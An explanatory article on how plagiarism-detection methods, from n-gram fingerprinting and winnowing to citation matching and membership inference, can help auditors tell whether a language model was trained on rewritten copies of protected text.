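# Detecting language models trained on rewritten text with methods from plagiarism research

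## Copied text and training data as two detection problems

Developers train language models on trillions of words, most of them taken from the web and some of them owned by people who never agreed to the use. An owner who suspects a developer can test the finished model for traces of their work, but the usual tests assume that the developer trained on the work as its author wrote it. A developer can instead have one model rewrite an encyclopedia article as song lyrics, train another model on the lyrics, and then truthfully say that the article itself was never in the training data.

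Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia articles "in a lyrical style" and trained Llama-2, an open-weight model, on the result. When they trained on the original articles instead, a standard test distinguished training articles from other articles without error. The same test, run on the same articles, did little better than chance after training on the rewrites.

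Data laundering means training a model on rewritten versions of protected text so that tests using the originals find nothing. For example, a developer might rewrite an article as lyrics and train a model on the lyrics. The auditor, who may be the article's owner or someone working for them, must show that the developer used the article, but has only the original text, which the developer never trained on.

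### One text or two

Plagiarism researchers have spent two decades on a related problem, detecting text reuse, which is text that someone took from another document, either by copying or rewriting it. An examiner starts with a suspicious document, which may contain reused text, and searches a large collection for its possible sources. This step is called source retrieval. In the next step, text alignment, the examiner compares the suspicious document with each possible source and marks which passages of one reappear in the other.

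Obfuscation, meaning any change that hides reuse while keeping the content, makes both steps harder. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives a pair of sentences with the same meaning and no word in common: "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". A program that counts shared words finds no match. But a reader who sees both sentences easily recognizes the match, and a program that compares meanings at least has both sentences to compare. Whole documents are usually easier than single sentences, since a rewriter tends to leave names, numbers, dates and technical terms unchanged.

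Precision and recall measure how well such a search went. Suppose an essay contains ten reused passages and a program flags eight passages, six of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of reused passages it found, is 6/10, or 60%.

In training-data detection, the auditor has one text and a model. A trained model is a large set of numbers that the developer adjusted slightly and repeatedly while running the corpus through it. The auditor cannot look up the text in these numbers and can only feed the model text and examine its output.

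This handicap hardly matters when developers train on text verbatim, because the owner's copy is identical to the training text. To detect training on rewritten text, the owner needs both the source document and the rewritten version, which is on the developer's disks if it exists at all. The owner is unlikely to guess it, because an article has a practically unlimited number of possible rewrites. In the setting that Li and colleagues study, the owner has their own texts, some comparable texts from outside the training data, a language model to write with, and the ability to query the suspect model. The owner does not have the training corpus or the instruction that produced the lyrics, and does not know whether anyone rewrote anything.

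### Scoring a guess about a model

What comes out of a model, at its most informative, is probabilities. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that in fact came next. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the loss is the average of those logarithms with the sign reversed:

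loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. The log-likelihood is their sum, −4.16, and the loss is the negative of their average, 1.39. If training on that text raised the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.14.

Membership inference is judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The classic clue is low loss, but this is weak evidence by itself because any decent model gives a low loss to boilerplate or a nursery rhyme. The auditor therefore compares the text's loss with the losses of reference texts, which are comparable texts known not to be in the training data. Suppose the owner's article has a loss of 1.9, and 3 of 100 reference texts have a loss that low or lower. If the auditor flagged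 every text with a loss of 1.9 or lower, they would wrongly flag about 3% of the texts that the developer never used. This share is the false positive rate (FPR).

To compare whole tests, researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random non-training text. Suppose a test gives higher scores to texts with lower loss, and three training texts have losses of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4, while three non-training texts have losses of 1.8, 2.2 and 2.9. The training text has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

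AUC can overstate how useful a test is, because it includes performance at thresholds that produce too many false accusations to hold up in court. A stricter measure is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed FPR, usually 1% or 5%. For example, an auditor might test 100 training texts and 100 others, with the threshold set so that exactly five of the others are wrongly flagged. If the test flags 30 of the training texts at that threshold, the TPR at 5% FPR is 30%, whereas random flagging would average 5%.

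Even with a low FPR, most accusations can be false when real cases are rare. If a developer trained on 50 of a publisher's 10,000 articles, a test with a TPR of 30% at 1% FPR would correctly flag about 15 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 100 of the others. Precision, the measure plagiarism examiners use, would be about 13%.

### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can use depends on what the developer has opened to them. The cases fall into three situations.

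An auditor who can read the training corpus can treat the training-data problem as text reuse detection. A plagiarism examiner checks one suspicious document against many possible sources, while the auditor checks one source against trillions of tokens of possible copies. Some developers publish their corpora. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on one corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and released the pretraining data together with the code that produced its synthetic part. With the right method, the owner of an article could find a rewritten version of it in that data.

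Most model releases do not allow this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. All 14 releases that they class as open source or reproducible gave enough information to replicate the training data, but none of the 27 that offered only open weights did. This split is partly a result of the classification, which took access to data into account, but the proportions are still informative. Between successive releases in the same family, disclosure scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six. The sample contains no models that companies offer only as a service.

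An auditor with probability access cannot read the corpus but can get the probability of every token in any text they choose, either by downloading the weights and running the model or by using an API that returns the probabilities. Loss-based membership inference needs at least this much access. Li and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their scores are computed from token probabilities, so it requires probability access rather than just an ordinary chat window.

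With text-only access, through a chat window, the auditor can read the model's replies but cannot see its loss. They can still prompt the model to continue the article or answer questions about it, then treat the reply as a suspicious document and compare it with the source. This gives the auditor a second text, but it is a poor substitute for the rewritten version, because the model generated it afresh and could have learned any fact in it from many other pages.

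### Rewriting without laundering

Proof that a rewritten version of an article went into training would not by itself show laundering, because developers now routinely rewrite training text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call synthetic rewrites "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". They make these rewrites by giving a language model a natural document and an instruction to write a different version. Developers use rewrites because computing power for training has grown much faster than the stock of good natural text. For general web text, they estimated that the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at their smallest computing budget to 32% at their largest. They then trained four models at the largest budget, with 0, 32, 50 and 100% rewrites, and the 32% model performed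 best. For mathematics and code, the estimated best share reached 100%. These models are small by commercial standards, so the exact shares may not carry over, but the trend gives developers with more computing power more reason to rewrite.

The rewriting is often drastic. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, turned web pages into tables, lists of frequently asked questions, tutorials and mathematical word problems, and released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text. They compared formats by training a small model on each and averaging its scores on 12 benchmarks. Pages restated in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, below the 13.77 of the best unaltered web corpus, while word problems scored 15.31. So a developer who cares only about quality has a reason to prefer the formats that keep the least of the source's wording, which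 are presumably also the hardest to trace. They also found that a rewriting model of about one billion parameters works as well as much larger ones, which suggests that anyone who wanted to rewrite text to hide its source could do so with little compute.

Recent model reports describe trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes over 8 trillion for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased from web pages. The K2 Team's synthetic pretraining text comes to roughly 10 trillion. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), engineers applied five rewriting prompts to pages from 110 snapshots of the web and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. They also had a language model revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting before training, which matches the opening case except that it didn't involve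 lyrics. Translation is common as well. The Nemotron 3 Nano team translated web pages from nine languages into English, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English documents in full into twelve Indian languages.

A developer can train on rewrites that someone else made. About 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token training corpus for *Motif 3* (2026) comes from collections released by NVIDIA, which include rephrased web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on the same family of collections, with the rephrased portions repeated several times. Either team could therefore truthfully tell a page's owner that it had not rewritten the page, even if its model had been trained on a rewritten version.

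Laundering differs from all this in intent, and an auditor might look for signs of that intent by checking whether the original text is missing from the training data, since a launderer has to keep it out. Developers who rewrite for quality often leave it in. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes training on each real document alongside its Wikipedia-style rephrasings, so a test that uses the original can still work. However, a missing original is not reliable evidence of laundering. For *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), developers had a model rewrite Korean web pages that their quality filter had rejected, then admitted the rewrites that passed the same filter. The originals were left out because of bad formatting, but to an auditor this looks exactly like laundering.

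Training on another model's outputs leaves an auditor in much the same position. The training data described in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, for instance, includes solutions to mathematics and programming problems written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Such text can carry over what the other model absorbed in its own training, though it need not be a version of any particular document. *Data Laundering* (2024) used the term for an extreme case, in which a "teacher" model was trained on the answers to a benchmark and a "student" was then trained to imitate the teacher on a different, legitimate dataset. The student beat chance on the benchmark without having trained on it, so access to the student's training corpus would not have helped an auditor.

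The other problem is the leaking of test questions into training data, which inflates benchmark scores. Leaks are usually accidental, and developers, who have the corpus, normally want to find them. Even so, they tend to search for exact wording. The Metis-1.6 report, *Think Twice* (2026), describes cleaning a corpus of about 805 billion tokens by matching 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or characters) against the evaluation benchmarks. A test question reworded thoroughly enough to break up every such run would stay in the corpus. Outsiders can seldom check how much leaked text remains. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined documented the overlap between training and test data fully enough to meet their criterion.

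## How text is disguised and what survives

Rewritten text usually keeps traces of its source even when a search for exact 13-word runs finds no match. These traces depend on the kind of rewriting. Word-by-word editing and translation leave quite different ones, so an examiner who looks for the wrong kind may find nothing.

One sentence about an imaginary town can show most of this:

"The harbour at Marren froze for eleven weeks in 1854, and forty fishing boats lay locked in the ice until March."

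The sentence has 21 words and therefore 19 word trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words such as "the harbour at" and "harbour at Marren". Factual anchors are the names, numbers, dates and technical terms that tend to survive rewriting, and the sentence has five: Marren, eleven weeks, 1854, forty and March. The table shows six disguised versions of the sentence and how many trigrams and anchors each one keeps.

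| Version | Text | Trigrams kept (of 19) | Anchors kept (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | The port at Marren cooled for eleven weeks in 1854, and forty angling boats lay latched in the ice until March. | 8 | 5 |
| Light rewrite | Ice closed Marren harbour for eleven weeks in 1854, trapping forty fishing boats until March. | 4 | 5 |
| Deep rewrite | For more than two months of 1854, no vessel could leave Marren; forty crews waited for the March thaw. | 0 | 4 |
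| German translation | 1854 fror der Hafen von Marren elf Wochen lang zu, und vierzig Fischerboote lagen bis März im Eis fest. | 0 | 5, but only Marren and 1854 in the same spelling |
| Back-translation | In 1854 the port of Marren froze over for eleven weeks, and forty fishing boats were stuck in the ice until March. | 6 | 5 |
| Summary | In 1854 ice kept Marren's boats in harbour until March. | 0 | 3 |

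### Word swaps and random edits

A crude program might produce the word-swap version by replacing four words with rough synonyms. A word in the middle of a text belongs to three trigrams, so one swap destroys up to three of them, and these four swaps destroy 11 of the 19. Longer runs are easier to break. If a rewriter changes every thirteenth word, no 13-word run survives, although more than 90% of the words are still the same.

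Researchers have used programs like this to produce test material. *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing* (Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues, 2013) describes a collection that the organisers of PAN, an annual plagiarism detection competition, built in 2010. Of its roughly 70,000 reused passages, 40% are exact copies, and a program altered most of the rest. The program shuffled, removed, inserted or replaced short phrases. It also swapped words for synonyms, narrower terms or antonyms, and sometimes scrambled the words while keeping the sequence of parts of speech.

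Random edits can produce text that doesn't make sense, for example by replacing a word with its antonym and reversing the sentence's meaning. A developer who wants good training text has little use for such edits, so results on them are a poor guide to laundered data.

People edit text differently from programs that make random changes. Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection*, checked by hand 20 passages from each of several collections that researchers had submitted to PAN. In the random edits, deletions and reorderings each made up about 36% of the changes and replacements 27%. In a collection rewritten by people, 70% of the changes were replacements and none were reorderings. The samples are small, but people have an obvious reason to prefer replacements, which keep the sentence grammatical.

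A rewriter can disguise text by swapping some letters for characters that look identical but have different computer codes, so a program that compares codes finds no match. Zarrabi and colleagues left this disguise out of their evaluation because a detector can simply swap the letters back.

### How people paraphrase

For the 2010 PAN collection, the organisers also paid online workers to rewrite passages as a plagiarist would. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues took the 847 rewritten passages of at most 50 words, and three linguists marked every change by type. The resulting P4P ("Paraphrase for Plagiarism") corpus shows how people rewrite text when asked to disguise copying.

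The typology has 20 types in four classes. Some types change individual words, as when "failure" becomes "failed" and the rest of the sentence changes to fit. Others change the structure, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or a relative clause into a main clause. A miscellaneous class covers changes of order, additions and deletions. Semantics-based changes express the same content in different words that can't be matched one to one. In one example, "I've got a hunch that we're not through with that game yet" becomes "I'm guessing we won't be done for some time".

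The most common type of change is same-polarity substitution, which replaces a word with another of roughly the same meaning, such as "cautiously" with "carefully". ("Same polarity" excludes changes such as "failed" to "did not succeed", which use an opposite and a negation.) It accounts for 46% of all changes, occurs about six times in an average passage, and appears in 96% of passages. Additions and deletions come next at 13%, and no other type exceeds 6%. Semantics-based changes make up 3%.

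The workers knew they were producing test material and were paid by the task, so their habits might not match those of real plagiarists. To check this, the researchers annotated about 150 real cases, some from plagiarism reported online and some from newspapers that had reused other reports. The same two types of change were the most common in both groups. Substitutions made up 36% of changes in the plagiarism cases and 27% in the newspapers, while additions and deletions made up 23% and 29%.

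Paraphrases also tend to be slightly shorter than their sources. The rewritten passages in P4P have about 8% fewer characters, partly because people cut words and partly because they choose shorter expressions. This difference is too small to be evidence by itself.

To find out which changes hurt detectors most, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues sorted the 847 passages into six groups by the mix of changes in them, ignoring same-polarity substitutions because these are common everywhere. They then checked how much of each group the 17 detectors from the 2010 competition had found. The recall figures below are averages over all 17.

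| What stands out in the group | Changes per passage | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches left unchanged | 7.7 | 13% |
| Spelling and formatting | 13.8 | 6% |
| Word order | 14.3 | 4% |
| Longer or shorter forms of a phrase | 14.1 | 4% |
| Additions and deletions | 14.1 | 3% |
| Semantics-based changes | 13.5 | 2% |

The clearest result is that the group with about half as many changes as the others was at least twice as easy to find as any of them. The kind of change seems to matter too, because the other five groups have almost the same number of changes and the semantic group was still the hardest to find. This evidence is weaker, because every detector did badly on these passages, which were the shortest in the collection, and a gap between 2% and 4% is small. Sorting the passages this way also couldn't show how much substitutions hurt detection, since almost every passage contains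 them.

A plausible reason that semantic changes are the hardest to detect is that they can leave no synonyms to match. A detector with a dictionary of synonyms can undo the change from "harbour" to "port", but the dictionary doesn't help with the deep rewrite of the Marren sentence, which replaces the frozen harbour and the boats locked in ice with "no vessel could leave" and contains no synonym of "froze". Those detectors mostly matched words or characters. Such a passage may be much easier to detect with methods that compare meanings.

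### Translation and back-translation

Translation removes almost all of a text's wording at once. One article retracted by the journal *Neuroscience Letters* was an English translation of a Chinese paper, and the plagiarism researcher Debora Weber-Wulff (2013) reports that no textual similarity remained between the two.

Names can still help a program detect a translated copy. In a 2010 test of 26 publicly available plagiarism detection systems, only Turnitin, a commercial service, recognised any part of a translated essay. According to Gipp, Meuschke and Breitinger, in *Citation-Based Plagiarism Detection*, Turnitin partly identified one of the five translations, and only because the text contained several unusual place names. The German version of the Marren sentence gives a program similar clues, because "Marren" and "1854" are unchanged, but matching "elf", "vierzig" and "März" to "eleven",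 "forty" and "March" requires knowledge of both languages. Translation into a different alphabet may change even the place name.

Back-translation paraphrases a text automatically by translating it into another language and then back into the original. In the back-translated passages that Zarrabi and colleagues examined, about half of the changes were replacements, 30% were reorderings and 20% were deletions. This mix lies between that of a human paraphraser and that of a program editing at random.

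The back-translation in the table shares six trigrams with the original, more than the light rewrite does, because a faithful translator tries to preserve the sentence. A common phrase such as "forty fishing boats" has one obvious translation in each direction and is likely to come back intact. A freer translator, or a chain of several languages, would presumably leave fewer shared trigrams.

### Summary, reordering and merging

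Paraphrase and translation mostly preserve a text's content, but a summary discards some of it along with the original wording. The summary of the Marren sentence keeps the town, the year and the month but drops the number of boats and the length of the freeze.

Zarrabi and colleagues measured this loss on 108 summaries. They took the top tenth of words in each source passage by tf-idf, a score that is high for words frequent in a passage but rare in other texts, and counted how many of these key words the summary kept. The summaries fell into three groups of similar size, which kept about 25%, 42% and 56% of the key words, or roughly two in five overall. An examiner looking for a summary therefore has to accept a match on less than half of the key words, and will also accept more chance matches between texts on the same subject.

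Reordering does much less damage to wording. If a rewriter moves one sentence to another place in an article, at most six trigrams disappear, all of which spanned a boundary between sentences. Reordering mainly disrupts the sequence. A detector that requires matching passages to appear in the same order in both texts may find several short, scattered matches instead of one long one, and might reject each as too short.

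Merging combines passages from many sources into one text. Student plagiarists do this by hand, and researchers call the result "shake and paste". Each source may contribute only a small part of the text. In one of the 2015 collections, made from real Chinese documents including theses, four suspicious documents draw on 78 sources in 109 places. The average reused passage is 423 characters long in a document of about 43,000 characters, or 1% of the whole. Comparing entire documents would barely reveal any single source, so an examiner has to compare passage by passage.

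Zarrabi and colleagues measured how many short runs of characters each passage shared with its supposed source. In about 60% of the pairs the overlap was only around 12%, and they concluded that these passages either had different topics or shared just a small fragment. The collection's labels for where reuse took place may therefore be unreliable. A developer who has a model write one textbook chapter from a dozen web pages would create the same problem, and the owner of one page might find only a sentence or two as evidence of reuse.

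### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can do all of this in one pass and at almost no cost. Li and colleagues list paraphrase, back-translation and changes of register among the ways to launder text. A register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as news, legal prose or song lyrics. Changing it alters vocabulary, sentence length and layout together. A human plagiarist has little reason to do this, because an essay must still look like an essay, but training data can take any useful form.

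The format of the rewrite also affects which facts survive. If a developer has a model turn the Marren article into arithmetic exercises, one of the formats that raise the quality of training data, the result might be "Ice traps forty boats in harbour for 11 weeks. Each boat normally lands three crates of fish a week. How many crates does the town lose?" This version keeps the number of boats and the length of the freeze but drops the town, the year and the month. The summary in the table does the opposite. An auditor who does not know the format cannot know in advance which anchors to look for.

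A model can also be used to rewrite text so that it shares few words with the original. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves a document's fixed parts, such as headings, citations and code, unchanged and produces three paraphrases of each prose passage. It then selects the paraphrase that best combines similar meaning with few shared words. Human plagiarists also try to keep the meaning while changing the words, but they usually rewrite less.

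In a harsher variant, the system also joined the prose into one continuous stream and removed names, numbers and dates, which made up about 9.8% of the tokens. Membership tests were already weaker on the paraphrased data, and they did even worse on this variant.

Readers struggle with paraphrased text as well. Wahle reports that people judged paraphrased plagiarism correctly 78.4% of the time for Wikipedia articles but only 55.7% of the time for scientific papers. Language models that Wahle's team trained on the different types of paraphrase reached 89.6% and 66.5%, respectively. Scientific papers may be harder to judge because their vocabulary is so standardised that independent papers on one subject look alike.

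### Anchors, function words, order and citations

Factual anchors such as names and dates survive rewriting because, unlike most words, they have no synonyms. Replacing "Marren" or "1854" with another name or date makes the text false, and a model trained on a history without names and dates learns less history. A developer who disguises a text to train on its facts therefore has a strong motive to leave most anchors in.

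Numbers survive rewriting less reliably than names, because a rewriter can make them approximate. In the P4P corpus, "a teaspoonful of vanilla" becomes "very little vanilla", and the deep rewrite of the Marren sentence changes "eleven weeks" to "more than two months". Both are same-polarity substitutions in the typology, which allows swaps between exact and approximate terms. A program that searches for the number eleven would miss the Marren rewrite, but one that converts units and allows for rounding might catch it.

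Anchors also have a weakness as evidence, because anyone who writes about that winter in Marren has to mention the town and the year, whether or not they have read the article. A combination of anchors is more useful to an examiner. Many documents mention 1854, but very few would mention 1854, Marren and forty boats together, and those few are worth a closer look. The case for copying is much stronger if the suspicious document contains the same wrong figure as the article.

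Function words, the short and very frequent words that hold a sentence together, can also reveal copying. Many text-matching programs discard them because they do not indicate the subject. Stamatatos (2011), in *Plagiarism detection using stopword n‐grams*, kept only these words. In the Marren sentence, this leaves the sequence "the, at, for, in, and, in, the, until". The word-swap version has the same sequence, although 11 of the 19 trigrams are gone, because the program replaced content words without changing the grammar. Stamatatos found that comparing sequences of function words worked significantly better than other methods on passages where the plagiarist had replaced most words with synonyms.

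The P4P figures help explain this. Changes to syntax and discourse make up only about 15% of the total, so most of the grammar of a typical human paraphrase remains, and the method depends on that. The light rewrite rebuilds the clauses and keeps only the function words "for", "in" and "until". The deep rewrite has a different sequence of function words, and a translation replaces them all. A language model that changes the register need not keep the old sentence structure either. Short sequences such as "in the" are also so common in English that only a long run of matches is useful evidence of reuse.

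A rewriter may keep the original order of topics even when no phrase survives. Suppose the Marren article covers the fishing fleet, the great freeze, the new lighthouse and the arrival of the railway. Someone who paraphrases or translates it paragraph by paragraph will cover the same four topics in the same order. Merging destroys this trace, and so can a new format such as a list of questions and answers. The order is also weak evidence when it is the natural one. Two independent histories of Marren would both put the freeze of 1854 before the later railway, so an examiner learns more from an order that the author chose freely.

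Citations combine the advantages of anchors and order. An author's name and a year look the same after most paraphrases, and plagiarists often copy the references along with the argument because finding new ones takes work. GippLab, a research group that develops plagiarism detection software, shows an English and a Chinese publication side by side, probably the pair that Weber-Wulff described. The two share no text, but in several paragraphs they cite sources in nearly the same order, and the English one has only seven citations that the Chinese one lacks.

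Gipp and colleagues tested the idea on 185,000 biomedical articles. They used seven methods that compare citations and two that compare text to pick out suspicious pairs, and asked 26 people, including medical experts and students, to judge the pairs. For each kind of disguise, they took the ten most suspicious pairs and checked how high each method ranked the earlier article as a possible source of the later one.

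The best citation method looks for the longest series of citations that two articles share in the same order, ignoring other citations in between. In ten cases where the articles were similar in structure and ideas rather than wording, it ranked the earlier article first in nine and no lower than third in the other. A text method that matches runs of 16 characters ranked the earlier article fourth or lower in six of these cases, including one where it ranked below fiftieth. The text method did slightly better on plain copying, ranking the earlier article first in all ten cases, compared with nine for the citation method.

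The comparison probably favours citation methods somewhat. They made up seven of the nine methods that proposed candidates, and the researchers only considered pairs of articles with at least one reference in common, so the study would have missed a plagiarist who replaced every reference. The approach also needs citations, and a passage with fewer than two has no order to compare. It suits scientific papers, but most of the web pages, novels and news articles in a training corpus cite nothing.

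## Matching shared words with fingerprints and passage alignment

When a text has no citations to compare, a program that looks for reuse has to compare words. It can do this quickly, and an examiner can check the result by reading the matching phrases side by side. How much rewriting the comparison can withstand depends mainly on the length of the phrases and how the program processes the words beforehand.

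### Counting shared n-grams

The program first puts both texts into a standard form, usually by removing punctuation and capital letters. It then lists the distinct n-grams in each text and counts how many appear on both lists. If A and B are the two lists, Jaccard similarity is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of distinct n-grams in both texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

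The Marren sentence has 19 trigrams and its light rewrite has 13. They share four, so together they have 28 distinct trigrams (19 + 13 − 4), and their Jaccard similarity is 4/28, or about 0.14. The deep rewrite shares no trigrams with the original, so their similarity is 0.

Jaccard similarity works badly when one text is much longer than the other. If someone pastes the Marren sentence unchanged into an article with 5,000 distinct trigrams, the similarity is only 19/5,000, or 0.004. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, therefore paired it with a measure called containment, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in one of the texts. The pasted sentence has a containment of 19/19, or 1, in the article. The light rewrite shares 4 trigrams with the original, so the rewrite's containment in the original is 4/13 (31%) and the original's containment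 in the rewrite is 4/19 (21%).

The program also needs a value of n. Small edits easily break matches between long n-grams. Short n-grams produce more coincidental matches, and single words ignore word order. Suppose a writer who has never seen the Marren sentence describes the same winter: "In the winter of 1854 the harbour at Marren was full of ice, and the fishing fleet stayed in port." The table compares this sentence and the two rewrites with the original.

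| Length of n-gram | Light rewrite | Deep rewrite | Independent sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 2 words | 0.26 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 words | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 words | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |

The independent sentence scores higher than the deep rewrite at every length, so no cut-off on this measure could catch the deep rewrite without also flagging the independent sentence, at least when only a single sentence is compared. The light rewrite scores higher than both at every length, but by trigrams the gap is down to two matching phrases.

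### Comparing millions of documents

Counting shared n-grams is easy for two documents, but a collection of 30 million documents contains about 450 trillion pairs. Broder's solution, now known as MinHash, replaces each document with a short list of numbers. It computes them with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

Suppose a program hashes all 28 distinct trigrams from the Marren sentence and its light rewrite. Each trigram is equally likely to get the smallest hash, and the two sentences have the same smallest hash exactly when one of the four shared trigrams gets it. The chance of a match is 4/28, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 200 different hash functions, the smallest hashes would match about 29 times, giving an estimate of 29/200, close to the true value of 0.14.

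Broder gets the same effect with less computation by using one hash function and keeping each document's smallest values. He judged 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough, so each document takes 300 to 800 bytes to store, whatever its length. He and his colleagues applied the method to 30 million web documents and grouped those with a similarity of at least 50%. They found 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million documents. In 2.1 million of the groups, all the documents were identical.

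A cut-off of 50% is strict for rewritten text. Suppose the program compares seven-word phrases and a rewriter changes one word in every 21. Each change replaces seven phrases, so a third of all the phrases are replaced and the Jaccard similarity falls to (2/3)/(4/3), or 50%. A lower cut-off would catch more rewrites but would also group more unrelated documents.

A fixed-length list of hashes also can't estimate containment. The smallest hashes of a book probably include none from any particular paragraph, so a copy of that paragraph elsewhere goes unnoticed. Broder instead keeps a number of hashes proportional to the document's length, which takes more storage.

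### Winnowing

To find a reused paragraph in a long document, a program needs hashes from all parts of the document, but storing every hash would take more space than the text itself. It has to choose some of them as the document's fingerprint and choose the same ones wherever the same passage appears.

Simple rules for choosing which hashes to keep can miss copied text. If the program keeps every fiftieth hash, adding one character at the start of a document shifts all the positions, and the new version may share no fingerprints with the old one. Keeping the hashes that are divisible by 50 avoids this problem because the choice no longer depends on position, but it can leave long gaps. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) tried this rule on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of 29,983 characters from which it had selected nothing, so it would have missed a copy of any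 passage in that stretch.

Winnowing first hashes every k-gram, which is a run of k consecutive characters or words. It then slides a window of w hashes across the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if several are equally small. The hashes it keeps, usually stored with their positions, are the document's fingerprint.

For example, suppose we use word trigrams (k = 3) and a window of four hashes (w = 4), and the first ten trigrams of the Marren sentence hash to 61, 24, 83, 47, 70, 35, 92, 18, 56 and 77.

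| Window | Hashes | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61, 24, 83, 47 | 24 |
| 2 | 24, 83, 47, 70 | 24 |
| 3 | 83, 47, 70, 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 47, 70, 35, 92 | 35 |
| 5 | 70, 35, 92, 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 35, 92, 18, 56 | 18 |
| 7 | 92, 18, 56, 77 | 18 |

The fingerprint of this part of the sentence is 24, 35 and 18. The program keeps three hashes out of ten because neighbouring windows overlap and often have the same minimum. A window and the one before it together cover w + 1 hashes, and the window adds a new hash only when the smallest of these is at one of the two ends. On random data this happens with probability 2/(w + 1). For the web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used k = 50 characters and w = 100. The formula predicts that the program will keep 1.98% of the hashes, and the program kept 1.99% of nearly two billion.

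If two documents share a run of at least w + k − 1 units, winnowing is guaranteed to find at least part of it. Such a run contains w consecutive k-grams, which fill a whole window. That window has the same hashes in both documents, so the program keeps the same minimum in both. Each fingerprint stands for k units, so winnowing reports a match shorter than k only when two different k-grams happen to have the same hash, which is very rare with long hashes.

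In the example, the guarantee covers runs of at least 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 words. The word-swap version of the Marren sentence keeps the seven words "for eleven weeks in 1854, and forty", so winnowing is certain to find it, here through the hash 18. The longest run in the light rewrite is "for eleven weeks in 1854", at five words. Winnowing can find this match only if the hashes of the new trigrams around it are large enough.

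A rewriter who changes one word in every k leaves no k-gram intact, so the documents share no hashes and winnowing finds no match. In the example, changing every sixth word removes the guarantee. The settings for the web pages are easier to defeat, because 50 characters without spaces are only about ten words, so changing one word in ten can leave no match.

Making k smaller would catch more rewritten text but also produce more coincidental matches. Schleimer and colleagues had experience with this from MOSS, a plagiarism detection service used mainly for programming assignments. In informal trials, they found a sharp threshold for each type of document. At the right k, almost every match came from copying, but at a slightly smaller k, many matches were obviously accidental. So there is little room to catch rewrites by lowering k.

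Winnowing still works when paragraphs are reordered, because each paragraph that is long enough produces the same fingerprints wherever it appears in an article. Among 20,000 of the web pages, the most common strings were menus, legal notices and repetitive code, so an examiner has to exclude such material. MOSS fingerprints the permitted text separately and ignores any match with it.

### From matches to passages

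A shared fingerprint shows that two documents have a phrase in common, but an examiner also needs to know where the reused passage begins and ends. Text alignment programs usually locate these boundaries in three steps. Seeding finds small matching pieces, extension joins neighbouring pieces into passages, and filtering discards the doubtful ones.

Seeds can be any small match. *Hashing and merging heuristics for text reuse detection* (Alvi, Stevenson and Clough, 2014) used hashed runs of characters. Most other entrants to the PAN competitions have used some form of word n-grams. *The Winning Approach to Text Alignment for Text Reuse Detection* (Sanchez-Perez, Sidorov and Gelbukh, 2014) instead compared whole sentences, and its system had the best overall score on the main test collection of the 2014 competition.

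Their program reduces words to their stems, so that "boats" and "boat" match, and attaches sentences of three words or fewer to the next one. It then gives each word t in a sentence s a weight:

weight(t, s) = (occurrences of t in s) × log(N / n)

Here N is the total number of sentences in the two documents, and n is the number that contain the word. If the documents have 200 sentences in total and "the" appears in 150 of them, each occurrence of "the" has a weight of ln(200/150), or 0.29. If "Marren" appears in five, each occurrence has a weight of ln(200/5), or 3.69. The program can keep common words because their weights are so low.

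The program treats each sentence as a list of weights and compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the sentences share no words. For example, suppose each common word in the Marren sentences has a weight of 0.5 per occurrence and every other word has a weight of 3. The cosine with the original is then 0.80 for the light rewrite, 0.34 for the deep rewrite and 0.45 for the independent sentence.

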